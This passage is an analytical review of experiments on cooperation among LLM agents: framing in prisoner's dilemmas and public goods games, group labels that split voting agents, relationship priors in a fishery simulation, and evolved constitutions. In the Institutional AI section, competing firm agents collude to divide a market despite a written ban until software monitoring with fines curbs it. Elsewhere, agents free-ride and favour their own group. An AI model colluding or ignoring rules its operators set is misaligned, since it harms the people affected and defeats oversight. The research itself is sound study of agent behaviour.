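The researchers then gave agents the story alone, the story with numerical payoffs, or the payoffs alone. Adding numbers to the story lowered the share of socially optimal choices by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the 14 models that played both versions. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, play that matched a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move, rose by 7.7 points. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop in socially optimal choices, because their overall rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points when the researchers ran 13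 models five times on a sample of the scenarios.

The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, story only | Change in socially optimal choices when numbers appear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | 79% | Almost none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | Almost none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | Almost none |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | Down 15 to 30 points |
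| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | Down 15 to 30 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | Down 15 to 30 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | Down 15 to 30 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | Down 15 to 30 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | Down 15 to 30 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | Down 15 to 30 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | Up |

Grok 4.1 Fast almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Gemini 3 Pro rarely did, so their cooperation could not have fallen much. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated often enough for a large drop to be possible, but they kept cooperating, so their stability is more informative.

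The numbers' effect is a little surprising, because the stories already rank the outcomes in words. The minister's text describes speeding up while the rival accepts limits as "my best outcome", and accepting limits while the rival speeds up as by far the worst. The numbers add the size of each difference and make a political decision look like an exercise from an economics course. Cobben and colleagues think this resemblance makes a model reason in a more self-interested way. A model might also recognise the exercise and give the textbook answer, which for a one-off prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

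Their analysis of written reasoning from four models, two of them Claude models, is consistent with both explanations. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common before suboptimal results than before optimal ones, while reasoning about total welfare was 21 points more common before optimal results. This is a correlation, and the reasoning may partly justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

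Removing the story seems to have had a much larger effect than adding numbers to it. When models saw only the payoffs in the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, they matched the equilibrium, which is to defect, 91% of the time on average. Mutual cooperation could therefore have happened at most 9% of the time, compared with 47% with the stories.

However, the bare payoffs include one number for each government and none for the civilians whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. An agent that accepts limits in the story but defects when given only the numbers may be acting consistently, because the people it was protecting don't appear in the second version. Comparing the story alone with the story plus numbers avoids this problem, since both versions contain the full story. That 10.6-point difference is therefore the better estimate of the effect of presentation alone.

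Lorè and Heydari's prompts, by contrast, always included the payoff numbers, and GPT-4 still went from 0% to 99%. Showing an agent the payoffs doesn't by itself stop a story from influencing it, at least if the story also changes the goal the agent is supposed to pursue.

### A public goods game retold as a community project

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a story in a larger, repeated public goods game with seven agents. In each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without that option. They then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute, and the game multiplied each group's pool by 1.6. In the retelling, the rules and arithmetic stayed the same, but the agents were members of a "community project initiative" who decided how much to invest, and the two groups were called the "Accountable Group" and the "Independent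 Group".

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original rules and 94.0% under the retelling. Its contribution could not have risen by more than 6.5 points, so this test could not have shown a sizeable positive effect.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, had far more room to improve. In the original game, it free-rode (gave 5 tokens or fewer, by the researchers' definition) in 69.3% of its decisions. Under the retelling, that fell to 45.7%. Its preference for the group with rewards and punishments hardly changed, from 28.0% to 28.6%, so greater use of that group does not explain the drop.

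Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the narrative did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour. A fall of nearly 24 points seems too large to dismiss, but it is too uncertain to rely on, because the original figure averages five runs and the new one comes from a single run. That run contains 105 decisions (seven agents over 15 rounds), but the agents could see and react to the group's past contributions, so one unusual opening could have influenced all the later rounds.

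o1-mini also behaved erratically in other single runs in the same paper. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, a token contributed in a group of all seven agents would return about 0.36 tokens to its giver instead of 0.23. That should have made free-riding less attractive, yet free-riding rose to 90.5%. Either o1-mini responds to incentives in a strange way or single runs vary a great deal, and both possibilities weaken the result for the story.

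The retelling also included some encouragement to cooperate. Agents read in its opening that earnings depend on how well the group collaborates, and when choosing a group they are asked to consider their own interests and "potentially" the community's overall success. In the original, they are only asked for the best strategy. As with the two friends, part of the effect could come from a hint about what to aim for.

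### Reasoning models and other differences between models

The contrast between o1-mini and Llama 3.3 might suggest that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to its setting. In the original public goods game, however, the two kinds of model started from very different levels:

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of decisions that were free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
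| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The first four models, which do not reason at length before they answer, each contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Li and Shirado found a similar contrast between GPT-4o and o1. People in the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, and only Llama 3.3 matched them.

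The written justifications fit the contributions. In a classification by GPT-4o, 28% of o1-mini's contribution decisions came with an argument for free-riding, compared with 0.1% for the four models without extended reasoning. On the other hand, o3-mini gave more tokens as its reasoning effort increased, so thinking longer doesn't simply make a model more selfish. (The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs.)

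A cooperative story can raise o1-mini's contributions by a lot and Llama 3.3's by very little, even if both models are equally sensitive to stories, because Llama 3.3's contributions have little room to rise. To compare the models fairly, researchers would also need a story or presentation that lowers contributions.

The results in GT-HarmBench partly fit the idea that reasoning models pay more attention to anything that resembles a strategic exercise. The GPT-5 models, which are also reasoning models from OpenAI, lost 15 to 30 points, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 lost almost nothing. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning the researchers analysed, was as steady as GPT-4o, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model without extended reasoning, lost as much as the GPT-5 models. How a company trains its models, and perhaps their size, must also matter.

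Llama 3.3's high starting point could explain why the community project didn't raise its contributions, but not why it kept cooperating when Cobben and colleagues added numbers to their stories. At least in these two experiments, the model seems cooperative and fairly insensitive to presentation.

The differences between models are much larger than the average effect of presentation. With the same stories, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how often it reached good joint results, so we can't assume that later models will cooperate more. The newest models they tested date from around the end of 2025. The effect of wording also depended on the model in Ye and colleagues' experiments and in *SODE*.

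Models can also fail to react when the situation changes. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares agents with people who played either a fixed partner or shuffled partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled ones, which makes sense because a partner who won't return can't reward cooperation later. Most models did not show this drop. Microsoft's Phi came fairly close to the human rate with a fixed partner but differed substantially from it with shuffled partners. The researchers also tried an alternative framing in blue and yellow, and instructions meant to discourage explicit game theory, but neither seems to have made the models match people.

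An agent like this could get a high robustness score while failing to respond to the one change that should affect its behaviour. A useful test would therefore vary the story and the incentives separately, keep the agent's stated goal the same, and use a model whose cooperation rate has room to rise or fall. On that last criterion, GPT-5.2, which cooperated in 59% of its prisoner's dilemmas, is a better subject than Claude Opus 4.5.

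## Shared labels and relationships between agents

A story told to a whole group of agents contains a lesson, but it can also give them something in common. Several recent experiments leave out the lesson and give agents only the information about which team or model family each belongs to, or who likes whom, then measure how the agents treat one another. So far, labels that divide a group have had much clearer effects than labels that unite one.

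### Two voting games

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed models from different companies and varied what the agents knew about one another. Groups of 9 agents used three model families, groups of 12 used four, and groups of 25 used five: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. All the models are fairly small, and anyone can download them.

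In a game called Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round, and the group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another agent, and a removal needs about two-thirds of the votes. The group wins once it shrinks to the size of its smallest family, for example from 12 agents to three. In both games, each agent sends a short message to two others per round and reads only the messages addressed to it.

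The researchers ran 50 games of each setup. In the games without labels, the prompt referred to each agent only as "an agent". With true labels, the prompt gave the agent's model family and those of the other agents. With shuffled labels, the family names were false, so a Qwen model might be told it was a GPT agent. In another set of games, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names.

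No agent can free-ride in these games, because the whole group succeeds or fails together. Backing an agent of the same family earns nothing. But under the Leader Election prompt, the leader will also speak for the group to humans and pass on their orders, so an agent might have some reason to want a leader like itself.

### How the researchers detected a split

Whenever one agent wrote to another, Del Giudice and colleagues checked whether the recipient's next vote matched the sender's. They used the results to map who tended to agree with whom, then applied two measures to the map. The first compares agreement between agents with the same label to agreement between agents with different labels. The second uses an algorithm to sort the agents into camps without using the labels, then scores how well the camps match the labels. A score near 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match.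 They reported a split only if both measures passed their statistical tests.

These are the scores for groups of nine, with three agents from each family:

| What the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Colours that matched the families | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Colours that cut across the families | 0.28 | 0.95 |

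Groups split into camps in every setup with visible labels and in no others. When the names were false, the camps followed the false names. The match between the camps and the models' real families was only 0.10 in Leader Election and 0.13 in Exclusion, so similar thinking among related models does not explain the split. The reputation of a company's models can't be the whole explanation either, because groups also split when the labels were colours, which have no such reputation.

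The agents mostly accepted the false labels in their prompts. When asked for their model family, they repeated the label in 78% of answers and gave their real family in 11%. In one election, a Qwen model labelled as GPT switched its vote to another supposed GPT agent, explaining, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

Two agents that never exchange messages count as never agreeing, so the scores reflect both whom agents write to and whom they follow. A group whose members wrote mostly to agents like themselves would appear divided even if they were equally open to everyone's arguments.

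### What the splits cost

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Extra text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 82% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 86% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 37% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 35% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 14% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 10% |
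| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 9% |

Across the two voting games, Del Giudice and colleagues report that labelled groups took about 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text than unlabelled groups, and that their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% without labels. These success rates match the table only if Exclusion with 25 agents is left out. Including it lowers them to 67% with labels and 81% without, so the gap hardly changes.

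The losses in Exclusion depend heavily on the deadline. A group of 12 had to remove nine or ten agents in 20 rounds, and even unlabelled groups took 17.3 rounds on average, so a short delay could turn a win into a loss. Leader Election is better evidence because unlabelled groups needed only seven or eight of their 20 rounds.

In the science task, the group elected a representative whose answer to a difficult question counted for everyone. One Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later, it switched to the wrong answer, which the group eventually submitted.

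Labels can have this effect on a single agent too. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the answers of seven peers who had all chosen the same wrong option. The models switched to that option 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. With meaningless colour groups, the rates were 16.4% for the model's own group and 4.2% for another, so the label reduced trust in outsiders more than it raised trust in insiders.

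When the models reasoned before answering, the rates for their own group and the other group were much closer, at 8.1% and 5.6%. But reasoning doesn't reliably prevent splits, since groups in the voting games split even though their agents often wrote thousands of characters of reasoning before voting. A model can work out the answer to a factual question for itself, but in an election it has little to base its vote on besides what it knows about the candidates.

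Every labelled group in the voting games contained at least three different labels. The games therefore show that different labels divide agents, but not whether a single shared label would unite them. A group whose members are all labelled "teal" would be closer to a same-story group.

### Playing against oneself

Long and Teplica (2025) came closer to testing a shared identity in *The AI in the Mirror*, which used a public goods game. Two models each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds. Contributions to the pool were multiplied by 1.6, and a model lost a net 0.2 points for each point it contributed. Long and Teplica told some models that their opponent was "another AI agent" and others that it was the same model as themselves. The second claim was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

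When neither player was told what to aim for, the supposed shared identity changed average contributions by about half a point at most. When players were given a goal, the effect was larger but had no consistent direction. GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less to its supposed twin when the prompt told both players to put collective welfare first, and 3.0 points more when it told both to maximise their own payoff. After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, those differences shrank to 0.5 and 0.1 points.

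In another test, four copies of Claude Sonnet 4 actually played one another. When instructed to prioritise mutual benefit, they contributed up to about 2.5 points more if they knew the others were copies. Unlike a colour, a model's name also gives a clue to how the other player will reason, so even this result may not come from a sense of belonging together.

### Favouring one's own group at a cost

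An agent loses nothing directly by voting for a member of its own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* tests how much this matters. It assigned eight agents to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In one version of the task, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the second version, it could also keep points for itself, so giving points away left it with fewer. The study measured favouritism as the number of points an agent gave to its own group minus the number it gave to the other.

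The table shows how much favouritism the label alone caused, and how much more the agents showed once they had a record of ten earlier rounds.

| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by the record, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
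| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

For most models, the label had much less effect when giving required a sacrifice. The voting games are more like the version without a sacrifice, so labels may have less effect in a public goods game than the voting results suggest. Some of the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) showed almost no favouritism here, and Del Giudice and colleagues tested no models that capable.

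The study tested why the record mattered by replacing it with invented ones. When the invented record showed both groups favouring their own members, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 9.0 points. When it showed everyone dividing points equally, Terra's favouritism was only 0.2 points. When it showed Terra's group favouring the other group, Terra also favoured the other group, by 9.0 points. All 18 models did so, though some only slightly. This looks more like copying than loyalty, and resembles the way conditional cooperators base their contributions on those of others.

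GPT-6 Astra also copied the behaviour it read about. It divided points equally in live games, where the other agents were also Astra and did the same, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a record of favouritism. Most models also took account of how individuals behaved. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group, at least when the labels weren't shown in the current decision.

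Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group (by 3.2 points) but hardly copied favouritism towards its own (0.8). Training against discrimination might explain this. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a larger GPT-OSS model refused to divide points between named groups in about 24% of trials without a persona and about 2% with one. A model that divides points equally may therefore have recognised a request to discriminate, rather than ignored the groups.

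A group can also repair a rift by responding visibly to mistreatment. In one scenario, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points if nobody had responded, 6.1 if the culprits had apologised and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand healed the division inside the group, but it also restored the agent's preference for its group over outsiders.

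### Friends and enemies at the same lake

A relationship gives an agent more information than a label does, because it indicates how to regard a particular partner. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested relationships in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). As in the fishery that Kumar and colleagues used, agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons, and the remaining fish double each month. Each month, agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. This is a social dilemma because an agent that overfishes gains at once, while everyone shares the later loss.

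The prompts gave each pair of agents a score of 1 or −1 for attitude (affection or hostility), trust, or influence (willingness to follow the other's proposals). Every agent saw the scores of all pairs, and the prompt explicitly told it to consider them in all its decisions, whereas a colour label carries no explicit instruction. Each agent also knew that the others had read the same text, which was not the case with the bedtime stories.

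Shen and colleagues rated each group from 0 to 100, mainly on how long the lake lasted and how rarely agents overfished. This table shows how many points higher groups of three scored when all relationships were positive than when all were negative:

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68 | 39 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 37 | 38 |
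| Qwen3 32B | 25 | 50 | −21 |

Each condition had only five runs, but ten of the twelve differences are statistically clear. The exceptions are Qwen's results for attitude and influence.

These large gaps could come from hostility reducing cooperation as well as from friendship increasing it. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with positive relationships as with no relationship text, so hostility probably accounts for most of its gap. Positive relationships raised Llama 3.3's scores in several setups, by as much as 41 points, while the other two models' scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

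Even a neutral relationship could do harm. When the prompt gave every relationship a score of zero, groups of three did worse than groups with no relationship text in 11 of 12 comparisons. An agent told to base its decisions on relationships, and then told that it has no feelings about anyone, may act as if the others don't matter. Without those instructions, the same model may treat them reasonably well.

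Shen and colleagues also had teams debate exam questions. Three open models resolved more of their initial disagreements when the prompt made them willing to follow one another than when it made them opposed (77% versus 34%). But a smaller share of those agreements were correct (58% versus 67%). A text that makes agents agree can therefore help them preserve a shared lake but also lead them to wrong answers in a debate.

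### An experiment with rival stories

In the games where agents had read different bedtime stories, no agent knew what the others had read. The stories affected which agents earned the most, but they could not serve as group labels. If the prompt had revealed them, "raised on the turnip tale" might have worked as a label, like "teal". Telling agents that they had all read the same story could assure them that the others shared it, as Harari's account requires, but revealing that they had read different ones could divide the group. This remains a guess, because none of the experiments here gave rival groups competing stories.

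A public goods game with two teams of four could test it. Each agent would choose how many of its tokens to keep, how many to put into a team pool with a multiplier of 1.5, and how many to put into a common pool with a multiplier of 2.

| Use of one token | Returned to the giver | Total for the giver's team | Total for both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Team pool | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
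| Common pool | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

In a single round, a selfish agent would keep its tokens, an agent that cared only about its team would put them in the team pool, and one that cared about everyone would put them in the common pool.

Some groups would receive no story, and others a neutral text of the same length. In a third set of groups, all eight agents would get the same story and be told that everyone had it. In a fourth, each team would get its own story, and everyone would know which team had which. The researchers would run each version with and without team colours, and repeat the third set without telling the agents that they shared a story.

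If a common story reduces division, it should raise contributions to the common pool in coloured groups back to the level of groups without colours, and raise them more than the neutral text does. If rival stories increase division, agents should move tokens from the common pool to the team pools. Total contributions might rise at the same time, so a collaboration score alone could make a divided group look successful. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. In its repeated prisoner's dilemmas, competition between groups combined with repeated play produced robust cooperation within groups, but neither did so consistently alone.

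The choice of story would matter too. The turnip tale has people and animals pulling together, which suits a group whose agents have different labels. The fable of the sticks is about brothers, and a blue agent could easily read it as advice to support the other blue agents. The two stories worked almost equally well in groups without labels, but they might have opposite effects on the common pool in a group with mixed labels.

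## Written rules in place of stories

The fable of the sticks does not specify which other agents count as an agent's brothers. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by writing the desired behaviour into the prompt as a rule. Several experiments from 2026 tested constitutions, which are lists of rules or principles that agents are told to follow. In one experiment, the blunt rule "contribute 10 tokens" produced nearly full cooperation, but agents kept obeying it after cooperation had become harmful.

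### Rules that a search wrote

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. One team of three needed 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other needed 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. Each agent saw only the squares around it and took one action per turn. It could move, gather, deposit, give resources away, send a message, rest, steal or attack. Every ten turns, the software removed the agent that had deposited the least, so at most two of the six reached the end.

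The researchers rated each group with a stability score:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the share of the two projects that is completed, survival is the share of agents remaining at the end, and conflict rises from 0 to 1 with the number of attacks and thefts. Negative totals count as 0. Because at least four agents always disappear, the highest possible score is 0.6.

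The researchers searched for good rules by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a constitution, starting from an adversarial one. The model used the current rules' scores to propose a new version, which the software tested in two simulations. High-scoring versions were the most likely to be rewritten further. Three populations of constitutions developed in parallel for 30 rounds and occasionally exchanged their best members. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the rules and played the agents, and only the text of the rules changed.

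| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 55% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 1% |

The vague principles stopped all the fighting but failed to get the work done. One agent carrying wood used its turn to announce that it was about to deposit the wood, reasoning that honesty meant sharing information. The top evolved rule doesn't allow this delay and, unlike any parable, specifies which command to use: "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately."

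The "Altruistic Helper" constitution, which prescribed generosity but no procedure, also did badly. It scored 0.22 because agents handed resources to one another instead of depositing them. The allegory of the spoons might cause the same mistake, though nobody has tried stories in this grid world.

The result is weaker evidence about selfishness than the scores make it appear. Depositing helps the team but also protects the agent that deposits, so following the best rule requires no sacrifice. The rewriting prompt also gave the search a hint about what to find, because it included questions about whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns.

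Kumar, Saito and colleagues emphasise that the evolved groups hardly communicated. But the biggest improvement in the search, from 0.254 to 0.517, came when a quarter of the agents' actions were still messages and gifts. Cutting messages and gifts to almost nothing added only another 0.06, in a game where every message used a whole turn.

The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the published rules. The two projects need 300 units, agents gather one unit per turn, and the removals leave at most 180 agent-turns in a game, so completing 91% of the work would be impossible under these rules. The software presumably let agents gather faster than the paper describes, so the ranking of the constitutions is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

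### A plain instruction in a public goods game

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) applied the same kind of search to a real social dilemma. Six agents received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.5. Agents could also spend one token to take three from another player. Every ten rounds, the software removed the poorest player, which made generosity riskier than in the bedtime-story games.

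The search produced three rules. Agents should contribute 10 tokens every round, spend one token on punishing a player who gave less, and announce that they will contribute 10. These rules are close to the plain instruction that the bedtime-story experiment lacked.

The researchers compared these rules with no rules and with rules that the agents wrote themselves. In the self-governing groups, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten rounds, and the group adopted amendments by majority vote. The researchers then changed the multiplier while keeping the evolved rules the same. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's scoring formula, assuming that removed players keep the wealth they had when they left.

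| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules | If everyone gave everything | If nobody gave anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.475 | 0.350 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.475 | 0.600 |

A separate set of games at 1.5 gave almost the same results (0.336, 0.376 and 0.472). To become as rich as they did under the evolved rules, agents must have contributed about 96% to 98% of their tokens. The models and games differ too much to compare these rules directly with the bedtime stories, but a short instruction can evidently bring agents about as close to full cooperation as the best fables can.

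Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the evolved rules' advantage to punishment. Across this game and two others, none of the 30 self-governing groups proposed that agents pay to punish one another. The researchers think groups are reluctant to write sanctions against their own members.

Their own data suggest a different explanation. At a multiplier of 1, contributions only move tokens around, so only punishment should reduce the group's wealth. Yet groups with no rules ended up about 13% poorer than they should have been, and self-governing groups about 3% poorer. The paper lists no punishment in any of these games, but the final scores are also slightly lower than productivity and survival imply, as they would be if agents had spent tokens on punishment. Agents apparently punished one another even though no rule required it. Under the evolved rules, everyone contributed, so there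 was no occasion to punish. Testing "contribute 10" without the punishment rule would show whether the threat of punishment had any effect.

The comparison between the two ways of writing rules was also uneven. The search prompt included the scoring formula, the option to punish and the fact that full contribution was best for the group. The standard text that asked agents for amendments included none of this. Many of the agents' own rules also relied on an authority that didn't exist. Under one rule, shortfalls would be deducted automatically, but no software did this.

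### Free-riders and hostile groups

A rule can specify how agents should respond to a free-rider, which the bedtime stories did not. If one of six players contributes nothing while the other five give 10 tokens each, the free-rider earns 22.5 tokens that round. If the other five follow the evolved rule and each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 15 tokens and ends up with 7.5, whereas it would have earned 15 by contributing.

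This deterrent fails against two free-riders. The rule limits each agent to one punishment token per round, so the other four agents can take away only 12 tokens in total. If the punishment is split equally, each free-rider keeps about 14 tokens, while one that switched to contributing would get 11.5 after spending a token to punish the other. Niranjani and colleagues did not plant a free-rider to test the rule.

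In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolved cooperative and free-riding rules against each other. Three agents started with rules to contribute at least 60% of their money, give less if the group's average fell below 30%, and punish persistent free-riders. The other three started with rules to contribute at most 15%, promise more than they gave, and occasionally give 20% to 30% to avoid detection. A search then rewrote the two sets of rules in turn for 30 generations.

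The cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777, and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782. Kumar, Singh and colleagues explain that the free-riders had to learn to contribute to avoid punishment, but there is a simpler explanation in the scoring formula. It rewards a faction for using the pool, penalises free-riding within the faction, and ignores the tokens that agents keep for themselves, so the search was rewarding the free-riders for reforming. By this formula, a score of 0.78 out of a possible 0.8 means they had reformed almost completely. The formula would also explain why the result was nearly the same at multipliers from 1.2 to 3.

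In another version, the opposing faction's only goal was to lower the cooperators' score. It started with rules to contribute nothing and punish only cooperators. The cooperators scored about 0.20 on average, and had already fallen to 0.178 in the first generation. The cooperators' starting rules may have helped the attack, because they called for giving less if the group's average contribution fell below 30%. If three agents give 60% and three give nothing, the average is exactly 30%, so any drop triggers that rule.

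These scores may be unreliable. The hostile faction's reported score reached 0.823, above the formula's maximum, so the software may have calculated something else. Each result comes from a single run of the search, and a software error spoiled nine generations of the hostile version. The paper prints the starting rules, but it describes the final rules for the public goods game only as contributions calibrated to punishment.

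The "deposit immediately" constitution did better when Kumar, Singh and colleagues tested it against evolving attackers in a larger grid world. It led for all 30 generations, by an average of 0.27. However, the evolved attackers were weak. A hand-written 20-line program that walked to the nearest opponent and attacked killed every cooperator by turn eight.

Story-primed agents only partly withdrew their contributions when they met a free-rider. This may be better or worse than following a fixed rule, depending on how many free-riders there are. Nobody has tested story-primed and rule-following agents against the same opponent.

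### When the situation changes

At a multiplier of 0.75, each contributed token loses a quarter of its value. Agents under the evolved rules still contributed almost everything, and their constitution, which had performed best, now performed worst. Niranjani and colleagues credit the better performance of self-governing groups to rules that follow the incentives. But groups with no rules also adapted, so much of the benefit probably came from leaving agents free to decide.

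The bedtime-story experiment gives little support for the idea that a story, by suggesting an attitude rather than a number, leaves agents the same freedom. Its agents hardly reacted when larger groups made contributing more costly, so a fable about unity might lead agents to waste tokens just as the rule did.

General advice to be good can also harm the groups that follow it. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents fish a shared lake without telling them how effort and stocks determined their catch. Some agents started with altruistic advice, such as to preserve the lake for future generations, and others with selfish advice. When fish reproduced quickly, groups of smaller models that started with altruistic advice sometimes caught too little and starved.

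These agents could also revise their norms by watching successful neighbours and by voting on a shared policy. Gupta and colleagues removed each option in turn, using three models. The average survival time, out of a maximum of 50 rounds, was:

| What agents could use | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Neighbours' results only | 17.6 |
| A shared policy only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 (calculated from the overall average) |

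An explicit common policy helped much more than learning from peers, which can spread the habits of whichever agent has profited most from overfishing so far. With selfish starting advice, groups that only voted lasted 38.2 rounds. But the benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. Voting can also produce a precise rule that agents are still able to change. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cut the agreed fishing effort from 1.0 to 0.6 within ten rounds and later set a range of 0.60 to 0.65.

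### Rules that agents ignore

Precise wording doesn't guarantee that models will obey a rule. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two competing firms that each chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. They ran each condition 90 times, with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and the researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

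With no rules, the average grade was 3.10. A written constitution that forbade collusion and market division lowered it only to 3.02. When software monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, the grade fell to 1.82, and the share of severe cases dropped from 50% to 5.6%.

Conflicting incentives can't fully explain why the ban failed. In the public goods game, agents followed a rule to give their tokens away even though their prompt said they had to accumulate wealth to survive. That experiment used different models, which may matter. Its rule, "contribute 10", also specified an action, whereas the ban on dividing the market prohibited an outcome that agents had to recognise in their own production plans. A story requires even more interpretation, so it might be just as weak against a profit goal, but nobody has tested this.

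### What a reader can check

Anyone with a log of the game can check whether an agent followed a written rule, such as contributing 10 tokens or depositing its wood. Kumar, Saito and colleagues count the readability of written rules as an advantage over behaviour that a model acquires through training. Stories are readable too, but predicting an agent's behaviour from them is harder. The Musketeers, the turnip tale and the Odyssey all praise people who join forces, yet they raised contributions by very different amounts. No experiment has compared how accurately people predict agents' behaviour from a story and from a rule, so the advantage of rules for auditing is still untested.

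Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate, and make most sense when mistakes have serious consequences, judgment is unreliable or flexibility would invite manipulation. Otherwise, the company generally prefers good values and judgment, and it tries to explain the rules it does set. The results at a multiplier of 0.75 fit the worry about rigid rules, but they come from one model and one rule with no exceptions, and a designer could have written a conditional rule such as "contribute 10 if the multiplier is above 1".

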